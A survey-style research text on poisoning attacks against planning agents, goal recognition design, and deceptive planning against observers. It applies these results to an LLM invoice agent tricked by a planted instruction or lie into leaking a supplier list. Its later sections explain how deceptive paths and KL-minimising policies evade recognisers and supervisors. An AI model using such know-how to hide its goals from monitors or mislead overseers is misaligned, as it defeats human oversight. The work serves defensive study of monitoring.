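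An attacker who changes where actions lead, but not the rewards they earn, cannot always make an agent adopt a target policy. If every action in every state earns the same reward, all policies remain equally good however the transitions are changed. Rakhsha and colleagues give conditions under which a transition attack exists. Their attack leaves the target policy's actions alone and makes other actions lead more often to the state with the lowest expected future reward. In a simulation with four states and two actions, they varied the margin by which the target policy had to outperform the alternatives. Changing rewards succeeded at every margin they tried, while changing transitions became impossible at margins above 0.85.

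These attacks work both on an agent that receives a complete but poisoned model to plan with and on one that learns as it goes. In the second case, the attacker can tamper with the feedback only when the agent departs from the target policy. The agent departs less often as it settles into that policy, so the average amount of tampering per step falls towards zero, and a defender who began watching late would find almost none.

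An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), lets the attacker alter rewards and transitions together, which requires less manipulation than altering either alone. It also mentions conversational agents as a case where an attacker would more naturally alter the transitions, because such an agent's state is the conversation history. This description also fits LLM agents.

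### A sound planner with false inputs

Environment poisoning seems to describe an agent with false beliefs better than the recognition models do, because it can explain odd behaviour without assuming a hidden goal. Like a poisoned reinforcement learner, the deceived invoice agent plans correctly, but for the wrong environment.

An attacker can also use the poisoning model to calculate how big a lie is necessary. The honest plan for paying the invoice costs 4, and the plan that sends the supplier list before paying costs 5. To make the longer plan better by a margin ε, the attacker has to convince the agent that paying without sending the list first would cost an extra 1 + ε. The original lie, that the bank refuses such payments altogether, is much bigger than necessary. Claiming that they take two extra steps to process would be enough, and might look less suspicious.

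The difference between reward and transition attacks also matters for LLM agents. In an MDP, the goal is part of the reward function, so altering the rewards resembles giving the agent an additional goal, as a planted instruction can. Altering the transitions resembles giving it false beliefs about how the world works. An attacker who can rewrite the rewards can produce any policy, but one who can only create false beliefs can only exploit the agent's existing goals. An agent whose only goal is to pay the invoice might send the list first if it believes that payment requires it. Once it has paid, it has no reason to send anything unless the attacker also convinces it that the payment failed. Protecting the goal from planted text therefore limits an attacker even if the agent still believes false statements.

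These attacks differ from attacks on LLM agents in other ways too. The attacker in these papers knows the true MDP completely, whereas someone sending a fake invoice has to guess which tools the agent has. The cost function measures changes to numbers, which is a poor guide to how suspicious a sentence looks. The guarantee depends on the agent finding the best policy or gradually learning it, but an LLM may ignore a lie that should change its plan, or act on one that shouldn't.

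The right response to an alarm also differs between the two models. Stopping the agent solves the problem if it has a hidden goal, but if it was given a false input, someone also has to find and remove that input, because a fresh copy of the agent that reads the same invoice is likely to make the same plan.

### Measuring how long a goal can stay hidden

Defenders can redesign environments too. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) do this before any agent acts. They start from a list of possible goals and ask how far an agent can get before its actions reveal which one it has. They then look for changes to the environment that would reveal the goal sooner.

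A sequence of actions is non-distinctive if it begins an optimal plan for each of two different goals. The worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) of an environment is the length of its longest non-distinctive sequence. If the agent behaves optimally and an observer sees every action, the observer knows the agent's goal after at most wcd + 1 actions.

Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two exits, one for domestic and one for international flights. Passengers heading for either exit can walk four steps straight ahead before they have to turn left or right, so the wcd is 4. A single barrier in front of the entrance makes everyone turn immediately, which reduces the wcd to 0 without making either walk longer.

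Keren and colleagues turn the calculation into an ordinary planning problem, using a method they call "latest-split", because listing every optimal plan for every goal would take too long in a large environment. For a pair of goals, the planner controls two copies of the agent, and each copy has to reach a different goal. The copies take the same actions together until the planner uses a free "split" action, after which each copy acts alone.

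A pair of actions costs 2 when the two copies act separately but 2 − ε when they act jointly, so the planner can lower the total cost by delaying the split. ε has to be small enough that neither copy gains by taking a detour just to stay with the other, and Keren and colleagues prove that this holds if ε is less than 1 divided by the second-highest optimal cost among the goals. The number of joint actions before the split is then the wcd for that pair of goals. With more than two goals, they repeat the calculation for each pair and take the largest result.

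In the invoice example, "invoice paid" and "list sent out" both cost 4, so ε must be below 0.25. With ε = 0.2, splitting after both copies have opened the mailbox and read the invoice gives a total cost of 2 × 1.8 + 4 = 7.6. Splitting after they have also fetched all suppliers costs 3 × 1.8 + 2 = 7.4. If the copies also make the payment together, the copy whose goal is to send the list wastes an action, and the total rises to 8.2. The lowest-cost plan has three joint actions, so the wcd is 3.

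### Removing actions

Keren and colleagues lower the wcd by removing actions from the environment. They look for the smallest set of removals that achieves the lowest possible wcd. Every goal must keep its original optimal cost, so that the changes do not inconvenience anyone who behaves optimally.

Trying every combination of actions to remove quickly becomes impractical. Removing an action can lower the wcd only if it disrupts the two plans that currently share the longest prefix, so the faster of their two search methods considers only the actions in those plans. It calculates the new wcd after each removal and repeats the process. They tested it on problems adapted from Ramírez and Geffner's plan recognition experiments, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

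| Type of problem | Problems in the set | Search completed | wcd reduced | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 94 | 95% | 21% | 3.45 |
| Grid with keys and locks | 163 | 85% | 47% | 3.36 |
| Logistics | 220 | 86% | 14% | 3.46 |
| Block stacking | 233 | 63% | 9% | 1 |

The method found no improvement in most problems, but when it found one, the reduction in wcd was often large. In one grid problem, blocking a single move reduced the wcd from 4 to 0. Whether redesign helps depends on whether the goals have alternative optimal plans. If each goal has only one optimal plan, removing any part of that plan leaves the agent with a worse plan or none.

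### Redesigning the invoice agent's tools

The invoice example does have an alternative, because the agent can pay using either a single supplier's record or the full list. Suppose the firm changes the payment tool to accept only a record from the single-supplier lookup. In Keren and colleagues' terms, this removes the action "pay using a record from the full list". Paying an invoice and sending out the list still take four actions each, but the two goals now share only their first two actions, so the wcd falls from 3 to 2.

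The bulk fetch now exposes the attacker's goal one action before the agent sends anything, because no optimal plan for paying an invoice includes a bulk fetch. With the original tools, the send call was the first action that ruled out payment as the agent's only goal.

The firm could instead remove the bulk fetch, which would make the attacker's goal unreachable and leave nothing to detect. Goal recognition design rules this out because it requires every goal on the list, including the attacker's, to keep its optimal cost. That requirement makes sense in an airport, where both groups of passengers have flights to catch, but a firm defending against theft only needs to preserve the optimal cost of legitimate tasks.

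| Tools available | Cost of paying | Cost of sending the list | wcd | wcd if the attacker's goal includes payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Payment requires a single lookup | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| No bulk fetch | 4 | Impossible | No second goal | No second goal |

The last column is for an attacker who wants the agent to pay the invoice as well as send the list. With the original tools, all four actions of an optimal payment plan fit both goals, so the wcd is 4. After the change to the payment tool, the agent can still look up the supplier and pay before it fetches the full list, so the wcd remains 4. The defender is still better off, because the first suspicious action is now the bulk fetch, which has to come before the leak, instead of the leak itself.

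The wcd measures how long an agent can look innocent, but a defender mainly needs to know how much warning there will be before the damage. In this example, the warning increases from zero actions to one, whether or not the agent pays first. The warning helps only if a monitor can pause the agent at that point. Logging the bulk fetch for someone to review the next morning would detect the attack earlier but not prevent it.

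Removing an action prevents the leak even when no one is watching, but it also prevents legitimate uses of that action. If the firm needs full supplier lists for its annual audit, it could give the bulk-fetch action only to the agent that handles the audit. Some newer architectures for LLM agents similarly restrict the available actions to suit each task.

The change to the payment tool also makes the smaller lie less useful. Before the change, an agent that believed the single-supplier lookup was out of order fetched the full list and used it to pay. Now it would conclude that it cannot pay at all. The attacker can delay a payment but can no longer get the agent to fetch the full list as part of an ordinary payment.

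### Agents that waste steps, and sensors that miss them

The redesigned tools work well if the agent behaves optimally. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015) extended the method to agents that behave suboptimally, through carelessness or on purpose, in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) bring this and their other extensions together in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*. The agent has a budget of extra plan cost. A careless agent may follow any plan within the budget, while an agent that wants to hide its goal follows an optimal path to a different goal for as long as the budget allows.

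If the agent in the airport problem can waste two steps, the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) rises to 6, and the single barrier that had solved the problem no longer reduces it. Three barriers bring it back down to 0.

The invoice tools have a similar weakness. If an honest agent may waste one action, it can fetch all suppliers by mistake, then look up the right one and pay. A bulk fetch then no longer proves that an agent is dishonest, and the wcd of the redesigned tools rises from 2 to 4. Since LLM agents make unnecessary calls, a monitor that stops every agent after a bulk fetch will sometimes interrupt an honest one. The redesign still helps if honest agents rarely make that mistake, because half of the honest payment plans with the original tools included a bulk fetch.

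Agents can also take more actions than planned because a tool fails. *Goal Recognition Design with Stochastic Agent Action Outcomes* (Wayllace, Hou and colleagues, 2016) defines wcd for such cases as an expected cost, because an unlucky agent could keep retrying forever. If each call in the invoice example succeeded nine times out of ten and otherwise had no effect, the three ambiguous actions would take 3 / 0.9 ≈ 3.3 calls on average. The paper also lets the designer limit how many actions are removed. In a small grid with three possible goals, blocking three moves reduced the wcd from 4 to 2.

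Keren and colleagues dropped the assumption of full visibility in 2016. An agent's actions may then point clearly to one goal without the observer knowing it, because no sensor recorded them. In a version of the airport that lacks some sensors, the barrier at the entrance leaves the wcd at 1, since passengers can take their first step unobserved. Adding one sensor beside the entrance reduces it to 0. For the invoice agent, the equivalent of that sensor could be a log of supplier lookups. A monitor at the mail gateway detects nothing until the list is being sent, however well the firm has designed its payment tool.

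Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Recognition Design*, adapted the method to plan libraries, where the designer removes rules for carrying out a goal instead of individual actions. They also introduced a stricter measure, worst-case plan distinctiveness, which counts the actions an agent can take before the observer knows its whole plan. The wcd never exceeds this number. The stricter measure matters for security because plans for the same goal can carry different risks. Both original payment plans pay the bill, but one leaves the agent with the entire supplier list.

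All these extensions still assume keyhole recognition, which Keren and colleagues name in 2019 as the problem they study. Their model allows for an agent that hides its goal within a fixed cost budget, but not one that changes its plan in response to the barriers and sensors it finds.

### Redesign that hides goals

The same techniques can make goals harder to recognise. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) treats the measure to optimise as an input to the search, so a designer can choose what the redesign should achieve. One of its new measures, goal privacy, is based on the fewest actions an optimal agent can take before its goal can show. In a grid where an agent might reveal its goal on its first move, removing four actions forced it to take four ambiguous steps first.

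In the invoice example, an honest agent can reveal its goal on its third action by looking up a single supplier. If an attacker disables the single-supplier lookup, or persuades the agent that it is broken, every optimal payment plan includes the bulk fetch. The agent then takes three ambiguous actions instead of two, so the lie also makes honest payments look the same as preparations for a leak until the fourth action.

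Other measures change the agent's route but not its goal. A designer can remove actions so that the agent passes close to certain places or stays away from them. Pozanco and colleagues suggest that an airport could make passengers walk past shops on the way to their gates. In their grid example, removing two actions reduces the agent's average distance from a chosen location from 5 to 3.86 steps, and its route to its goal is still a shortest one. Such an agent would pass the test in which a recogniser checks whether each action belongs to an optimal plan for the user's goal.

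Their method first uses a planner to generate the optimal plans for each goal, then searches for actions to remove. On problems that both methods could improve, it matched the results of Keren and colleagues' 2014 method and was far faster, averaging 1.1 seconds on one set of grid problems compared with 119.9. But within a 15-minute limit, it improved only about 16 percent of problems on the transparency and privacy measures and 27.5 percent on the distance measures. Some problems had so many optimal plans that generating them took all the available time.

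### Learning how real agents behave

A fixed budget of wasted steps is a crude way to describe an agent that makes systematic mistakes. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) replace the assumption of near-optimal behaviour with a model of how the agent behaves. The model can be a formula, such as one for an agent that gives too much weight to immediate rewards, or a neural network trained on recorded decisions. They calculate worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) by using the model to predict the agent's path to each goal and counting the actions the paths share at the start.

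Calculating the wcd of every possible redesign would be slow, so they trained a second neural network to predict it. For one type of agent, they generated 150,000 random grid layouts, calculated the wcd of each, and used 80 percent for training and the rest for validation. On 13 × 13 grids with optimal agents, the mean squared error was about 0.18, or a typical error of less than half a step.

They then use the predictor to redesign a grid. Because it is a neural network, they can calculate which change to the layout should lower the predicted wcd most. They make that change if it is valid, recalculate, and continue. The procedure minimises

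wcd(w′, h) + Σ λᵢ (cᵢ(w, w′) − Bᵢ)

where w is the original environment, w′ the redesigned one and h the model of the agent. For each type of change i, cᵢ is the cost of the changes, Bᵢ is the budget, and λᵢ sets how heavily the cost counts. The method can therefore handle several types of change at once, such as blocking some cells and unblocking others.

In simulations on 200 random 6 × 6 grids with optimal agents, Kasumba and colleagues' method reduced wcd about as much as an exhaustive search. With a budget of 19 changes, it took 0.2 seconds, while the exhaustive search took about 2. On 13 × 13 grids, neither exhaustive search nor the 2014 method finished any grid within an hour. Kasumba and colleagues' method reduced wcd more than a simpler search that always made the best single change available. It also worked in a cooking game where the designer could move ingredients and equipment,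 and with simulated agents that overvalued immediate rewards.

Kasumba and colleagues also tested the method on people. In the first experiment, 200 workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each played 15 games in which they moved through a 6 × 6 grid to a goal. The researchers trained a neural network on about 70,000 decisions by 160 of the workers and used the other 40 for validation and testing. The network predicted the test group's next move correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for a model that assumed people take a shortest path. Some of that difference may come from ties, since a person can take a different shortest path from the one the model picks.

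The second experiment tested whether redesigned grids made people's goals easier to recognise. Kasumba and colleagues created 30 grids and prepared four versions of each, with up to 20 changes:

- the original grid;
- a redesign by the simpler search, using the learned model of human behaviour;
- a redesign by their own method, assuming optimal behaviour;
- a redesign by their own method, using the learned model.

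The researchers randomly assigned each of another 200 workers to one of the four versions. Each worker played all 30 grids, with a randomly chosen goal in each. For every pair of workers with different goals in the same grid, the researchers counted how many actions overlapped. They also gave the first part of each worker's moves to a program that used Bayes' rule to infer the goal.

Their method with the learned model produced the least overlap and the most accurate inferences. The overlap result is the stronger evidence, because it compares people's actual moves. The inference program used the same learned model of behaviour that had guided the redesign, which may have given those grids an advantage.

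A firm could follow the same steps with an LLM agent by recording its tool calls on ordinary tasks, training a model to predict them, and testing changes to the tools against that model. The firm would not have to assume that the agent always chooses the shortest plan. But Kasumba and colleagues assume that behaviour stays the same after the training data is collected, and a planted instruction can change an LLM agent's behaviour on the very next call. Records of normal work would show how often agents fetch the full supplier list by mistake, but not what an agent does after reading a hostile invoice. The firm would need to record attacks as well, and an attacker could still write one that differs from all of them.

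## Plans that mislead an observer, 2017 to 2026

Keren and colleagues' deceptive agent heads for a different goal until it has used up its budget of wasted steps. Researchers in deceptive planning look for better strategies, studying which plan keeps an observer from identifying the agent's goal for longest and how many extra steps it takes. Defenders can also use the results to see how late a goal recogniser might still be wrong.

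### Showing a false goal or hiding the real one

*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) considers an agent crossing a map towards one of several possible destinations. In its example, an observer watches a convoy escorting an important passenger and will send an assassin once the destination is clear.

The terms simulation and dissimulation come from military theory. Simulation means showing something false, and dissimulation means hiding something real. On a map, an agent simulates when the observer thinks a false goal is more likely than the real one. It dissimulates when the observer thinks some other goal is at least as likely as the real one.

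A step is truthful if the real goal looks more likely to the observer than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise. The last deceptive point is the final deceptive step on a path, after which the real goal looks the most likely until the end. Masters and Sardina assume that all goals look equally likely at the start and that the observer sees the agent stop at its destination, so every path has such a point.

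An agent could postpone this point indefinitely by walking in circles. Masters and Sardina therefore measure how much closer the agent has come to its goal by then, rather than how many steps it has taken.

Their observer is a simplified version of Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 recogniser. For an agent that started at s and is now at n, the cost difference for a goal g is

Δ(g, n) = cost(n, g) − cost(s, g)

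The goal with the lowest value looks the most likely. Which goal this is depends only on the start and the current location, so a planner can work it out in advance for every place on the map.

### The radius where deception stops working

Let a be the cost from the start to the real goal, b the cost from the start to a false goal, and c the cost between the two goals. Take a location on an optimal path between the goals, at cost β from the real one. Its cost from the false goal is c − β. The two goals look equally likely there if

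β − a = (c − β) − b

which gives

β = (a + c − b) / 2

No location at a cost of less than β from the real goal can be deceptive. Let c be the lowest cost between the real goal and the false goal. If a location is at cost d from the real goal, its cost from the false goal is at least c − d, since otherwise there would be a route between the two goals costing less than c. When d is less than β, the real goal therefore has the lower cost difference. This argument requires every move to cost the same in both directions. With several false goals, the smallest β applies. If a map has no location at exactly that distance, β is only a lower bound on the true radius.

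Suppose an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid, starting at (0, 0). The real goal is at (6, 4) and the false goal at (6, −4). Both goals are 10 steps from the start and 8 steps from each other, so the radius is (10 + 8 − 10) / 2 = 4.

| Route | Total steps | Steps up to the last deceptive point | Steps left after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to row 4, then right | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Along row 0, then up | 10 | 6 | 4 |
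| Down to row −1, right, then up | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| To the false goal, then up | 18 | 14 | 4 |

The path along row 0 hides the real goal for six of its ten steps without making the path longer, because the agent stays equally far from both goals. With two extra steps, the agent can use row −1, where the false goal looks more likely. No detour can bring it closer than four steps from the real goal before its destination becomes clear.

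The radius depends on how the goals are arranged. If the false goal lies on an optimal path to the real one, then a = b + c and the radius is c, so the deception can last until the agent reaches the false goal. If the real goal lies on the way to the false one, the radius is 0 and the path doesn't reveal the real goal until the agent stops there.

### What a deceptive path costs

Masters and Sardina compared four ways of generating deceptive paths on 50 problems set on video game maps, each with three extra candidate goals. They checked whether each path was still deceptive at various points on the way to the radius.

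| Path | Average cost | Deceptive halfway to the radius | Deceptive just before the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal path to the real goal | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| To the false goal first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Through a deceptive point at the radius | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, favouring steps near the false goal | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| The same, with all truthful steps excluded | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

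The last method kept the goal hidden all the way to the radius, with a path cost about 15 percent above optimal, compared with 74 percent for visiting the false goal first. Optimal paths, though not designed to deceive, also hid the goal early on, and 78 percent of them were still deceptive a tenth of the way to the radius.

These results assume an observer who expects efficient behaviour and does not expect deception. Masters and Sardina consider this reasonable for a first encounter. They point out that a person who saw the agent reach the false goal and carry on would realise at once that it was not the destination, but the recogniser would keep favouring it. They also warn that goal recognition design, by making goals show earlier, lets a deceptive agent signal a false goal earlier too.

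### From maps to other planning problems

*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) extended these ideas to any classical planning problem. Price and colleagues describe deception as behaviour that could mislead an observer, whatever the agent intends. An action is truthful if it begins an optimal plan for the real goal from the current state, and deceptive otherwise. By this definition, the path along row 0 contains no deceptive actions. They argue that an observer who still considers the real goal possible may be confused but holds no false belief.

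Their most deceptive methods use landmarks. One finds the false goal that shares the most landmarks with the real goal, achieves it, and then turns to the real goal. Another achieves only the shared landmarks before continuing to the real goal. In a grid with locked doors, where the optimal plan had a cost of 24, the first method produced a plan with a cost of 48 and 14 deceptive actions, and the second produced one with a cost of 30 and 4 deceptive actions.

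Other methods send the agent through an intermediate state, such as a centroid, which is a state with the lowest average cost to all the candidate goals. An agent heading there does not commit to any of them. Leaving the real goal out of the calculation moves the centroid towards the false goals.

Price and colleagues tested 12 such methods and a simpler simulation method on 10 problems in each of three domains, with three candidate goals per problem. The table gives average plan costs and, in brackets, how much of the time a landmark-based recogniser failed to rank the real goal first.

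| Plan | Grid navigation | Block stacking | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 6.8 (31%) | 8.0 (33%) | 13.7 (40%) |
| Through the goal with the most similar landmarks | 15.6 (85%) | 21.9 (79%) | 22.3 (91%) |
| Through the centroid | 10.8 (69%) | 10.8 (42%) | 16.7 (41%) |

Plans with higher costs were generally more deceptive, but the centroid plans in logistics cost 22 percent more than optimal ones and misled this recogniser hardly any more often. Yet those plans scored among the best on Price and colleagues' measure, which divides the share of deceptive actions by the share of the cost that goes to deception. The measure lets researchers compare plans without choosing a recogniser, but it poorly predicts how a particular recogniser will perform.

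In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018), the observer receives a limited record in which different actions can produce the same entry. A plan is k-ambiguous if the complete record is consistent with the agent having achieved any of at least k goals, so the definition does not depend on any particular recogniser. Suppose the office agent's log showed only that it had fetched supplier data and then contacted an outside service. Paying the invoice and sending out the supplier list would leave identical records, so either plan would be 2-ambiguous even after it had finished. To tell them apart, the defender would need a more detailed log rather than a better method of inference.

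### Choosing the most deceptive policy

Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, treat deception as an optimisation problem in a Markov decision process. Their observer assigns each goal G a probability proportional to

P(G) × exp(V_G(current state) − V_G(start))

P(G) is the prior probability of the goal. V_G(s) is the value the observer expects for an agent travelling from s to G, and it rises as the remaining cost falls. Only the start and the current state matter, as in Masters and Sardina's model. The parameter α sets how much inefficiency the observer expects.

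The agent then receives a penalty in each state. To simulate, it uses the penalty

1 + P(real goal) − P(most likely false goal)

which falls to 0 when the observer is certain of a false goal. To dissimulate, it uses the sum of the differences between the probabilities of all pairs of goals, which is 0 when they are equally likely. A linear program finds the policy with the lowest expected total penalty among those that reach the real goal with the highest possible probability. Its variables are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. Since the agent could linger in states without a penalty, another linear program picks the shortest of the equally deceptive policies.

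Savas and colleagues found that deception becomes impossible if the observer expects very inefficient behaviour. When α, which sets this expected inefficiency, is high, all goals look about equally likely wherever the agent goes, so the agent's best policy is to take the shortest path. Similarly, a clever plan cannot mislead a monitor for LLM agents that tolerates many unnecessary tool calls, but even an honest plan reveals very little to it.

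In the first of the online studies, 320 participants saw part of a path and guessed its destination. The optimised path led to wrong guesses about ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as a path from an earlier method that made local improvements. Visiting the false goal first also worked well. In another online study, with 240 participants and four possible goals, that strategy failed because the false goal lay on the shortest route to the real one, and the optimised path misled people significantly more often.

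A tight deadline can prevent an agent from deceiving an observer. Savas and colleagues planned a journey through Manhattan using real traffic speeds, and required the agent to arrive on time with a probability of 80 percent. The agent first headed for a false destination when the limit was 40 minutes, but took a shortest route when it was 30. A limit on tool calls might similarly constrain a manipulated agent. With a limit of four calls, the office agent could not both pay the invoice and send out the list, but an attacker could drop the payment and still get the list. The missing payment might then reveal the attack, though only after the leak.

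### How recognisers perform against deceptive plans

In *Mitigating Deception and Interference in Online Goal Recognition Systems*, Serina, Chiari and colleagues (2026) tested two recognisers that make a new prediction after every action. One counts landmarks, and the other is a neural network trained on sequences of actions. They used 350 problems in each of four domains, one about stacking blocks and three about transport.

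They tested two kinds of deceptive plan from Price and colleagues' work, the centroid method and the one that first achieves the goal with the most similar landmarks. They also tested "interference", in which an intruder inserts, deletes or replaces entries in the observer's record. Interference leaves the agent's real plan unchanged, unlike plan manipulation, which changes the plan and can leave the record accurate.

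The table shows the percentage of correct predictions across all domains, with and without a defence that Serina and colleagues designed.

| Attack | Landmark recogniser | With defence | Neural recogniser | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 43.6 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| Insert false actions | 39.7 | 40.5 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| Delete actions | 38.1 | 37.4 | 46.7 | 45.9 |
| Replace actions | 36.5 | 36.7 | 44.7 | 45.2 |
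| Plan through a centroid | 28.8 | 33.8 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Plan through a similar goal | 11.1 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 19.6 |

Accuracy was only about 50% even without an attack, because the score includes predictions made after the first few actions, when several goals still fit what had been observed. Falsifying the record lowered accuracy modestly, and deceptive plans lowered it much more. Against the strongest deceptive plans, the defence recovered only 5 points for the landmark recogniser and 1 for the neural one.

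Some of that drop is unavoidable. An agent that fully achieves a false goal before turning to its real one behaves, for much of its plan, just like an agent that has only the false goal. The low scores partly measure how long that part of the plan lasts.

One of the defence's two parts removes suspicious entries from the record. It keeps an action if enough of its preconditions held at the time or enough of its effects help later actions. This can catch a false entry, but it keeps every action in a manipulated plan, because those actions really happen and their preconditions hold.

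The other part checks whether the agent seems to be moving away from a goal. After i actions, it adds i to the estimated number of actions still needed for that goal. The total stays level if the agent is heading efficiently towards the goal and rises if it is not. If the recent trend has a positive slope m, the defence multiplies the goal's score by

1 − arctan(m) / (π/2)

On the five-action invoice plan, this helps the attacker. With exact distances, the totals for "invoice paid" are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and those for "list sent out" are 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. When the agent pays, the total for sending the list rises by 1, so the defence halves that goal's score just before the leak. The score for payment falls only after the agent has sent the list. If the defender has included the combined goal among the possible goals, the total for that goal stays at 5 throughout and the defence never lowers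 the goal's score.

*Adversarial Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Nichols, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) exploits another weakness of neural recognisers. Its planner penalises distance, but reduces the penalty for stretches of path that should mislead a neural network. It estimates this reduction with its own recurrent network, a type designed for sequences. The observer uses a separate network with the same design, trained on different paths.

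The observer had to choose among five possible goals, so random guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time. On near-optimal paths, it identified the correct goal 46 percent of the time on average. On paths planned to make it confident in a false goal, its accuracy fell to 10 percent, which is worse than guessing and shows that it was being led to particular wrong answers. These paths were at most 16 percent longer than optimal. Paths planned to make it uncertain reduced its accuracy to about 17 percent, close to guessing.

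The planner never had access to the observer's network, so keeping a monitor's parameters secret may not protect it if an attacker can train a similar monitor. But Nichols and colleagues had trained the observer only on near-optimal paths, and it did not account for deception. Their results don't show how well it would have done after training on deceptive paths.

### Observers that learn or intervene

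Some deceptive planners do not need a detailed model of the observer. Those in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) use estimates of each action's value for each candidate goal. One method picks actions that make progress towards the real goal while keeping the alternatives as evenly matched as possible. The other mixes honest and irrational behaviour. Both made goals harder to identify for a recogniser and for 69 people who were not naive observers, though the goals still became clearer as the agent took more actions.

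Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested an observer that learns from experience. An agent made 400 trips across a grid with five possible goals. On each trip, the observer, a neural network, predicted the goal from the first 40 to 60 percent of the path, then updated itself using the full path and the correct answer.

Liu and colleagues' ambiguity method worked well at first but lost its effect as the observer learned its patterns. An agent that adjusted its policy after every encounter also fell behind, because each adjustment responded to the observer as it was before its latest update. Cao and colleagues' own method prepares for those updates. After every two encounters, it changes the policy from which the next adjustments start, based on how the observer has been learning. Throughout the 400 encounters, this kept the probability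 the observer assigned to the real goal lower than any other method, though the agent's paths were slightly longer.

In a further test, a pirate used the observer's predictions to chase the agent. As the observer learned from past encounters, the pirate caught agents more often whichever method they used, including Cao and colleagues' method, which was designed to anticipate the observer. It still caught their agent least often.

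Both sides receive unusually good feedback in this experiment. The agent sees the observer's predicted probabilities after every encounter, while someone sending fake invoices might learn only whether the supplier list arrived. The observer always learns the real goal. In practice, a firm may never discover a successful leak, and a monitor that treated undiscovered attacks as examples of normal work could even learn to ignore such attacks.

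Most of this research also assumes that the observer only watches. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) lets the observer block routes or make them harder to travel, depending on which goal it thinks the agent is probably heading for. The agent chooses a path that gives the observer little useful information for that decision. In simulations, this led to easier journeys than ordinary deceptive planning or planning for the worst case, provided the observer intervened while the deception still mattered. Passive observers remain common in newer work, including *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), which extends deceptive planning to groups of agents that replan as they go.

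For the office agent, a monitor that can block a tool call is the kind of observer Suttle and colleagues describe. Deception affects the monitor only if its response depends on what it infers from the agent's actions. For example, a rule that blocks every email containing the full supplier list works no matter how innocent the earlier actions look.

### An agent with nothing to hide

A manipulated LLM agent differs from all these deceivers because only the attacker is trying to hide anything. If asked for its plan, the agent might well mention the supplier list.

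The last deceptive point still applies, because an observer calculates it from actions and costs without knowing the agent's intent. Suppose the office agent has the combined goal of paying the invoice and sending out the list. That goal costs 5, and payment, which costs 4, lies on the way to it. The radius formula gives (5 + 1 − 4) / 2 = 1. The formula assumes that moves are reversible, and the agent cannot undo a payment, but comparing the cost differences directly gives the same answer. With equal priors, payment alone and the combined goal look equally likely until the send call. With the redesigned payment tool, the combined goal costs 6 and the radius is 2, so the combined goal looks more likely as soon as the agent makes the bulk fetch.

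Deception also adds less work for this attacker. In Price and colleagues' experiments, achieving a false goal first raised the average plan cost by 63 to 174 percent. The office agent's decoy is the task the user requested, paying the invoice, which the agent would do anyway. The firm pays for the extra tool call. The trade-off between plan cost and deception therefore protects the defender much less here than on a map.

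The attacker has less control than a deceptive planner, however, because the model may not respond to the planted text as intended. Results about the best possible deceptive plan therefore describe an upper limit that a real attack may not reach.

Recognition accuracy can be the wrong measure if the attacker uses a false belief, such as the lie about the bank, because payment remains the agent's only goal. A recogniser that output "invoice paid" after every action would score 100 percent on Serina and colleagues' test while the list left the firm. The defender also needs to check how the agent reaches its goal.

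Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2019), in *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control*, come closer to this question. A supervisor gives an agent a reference policy, and the agent secretly pursues a different task while trying to look as if it is following the policy. The agent minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

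KL(Q ‖ R) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x) / R(x))

Here, Q(x) is the probability of a path x under the agent's own policy, and R(x) is its probability under the reference policy. In one example, an agent that follows the reference policy ends up in an undesirable state 10 percent of the time. An agent that always ends up there has a divergence of 2.30. An agent that ends up there 20 percent of the time has a divergence of 0.04, which is very hard to detect from a few runs.

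This divergence limits every possible detector. *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* (2023) applies the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which says that for any statistical test,

false positive rate + false negative rate ≥ ½ exp(−KL)

*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) explains that a false positive in this setting means mistaking a well-intentioned agent for a deceptive one. The inequality involves only the two distributions, so it holds whether the agent is hiding its goal or someone else has misled it.

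Suppose a monitor must decide whether to stop the office agent after its third action. Honest agents fetch all suppliers half the time, and manipulated agents always do. The divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.25. The lowest achievable total is 0.5. Stopping every bulk fetch achieves this, catching all the attacks but interrupting half the honest agents. If honest agents made a bulk fetch only 2 percent of the time, the lowest total would fall to 0.02.

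A supervisor can therefore make attacks easier to detect by choosing a reference policy that leaves less room for them. Karabag and colleagues show that finding the best policy is generally a hard optimisation problem, and their method assumes that the supervisor knows which hidden goals the agent might have. For the office agent, an instruction to always use the single-supplier lookup could have much the same effect as redesigning the payment tool, as long as honest agents follow it.

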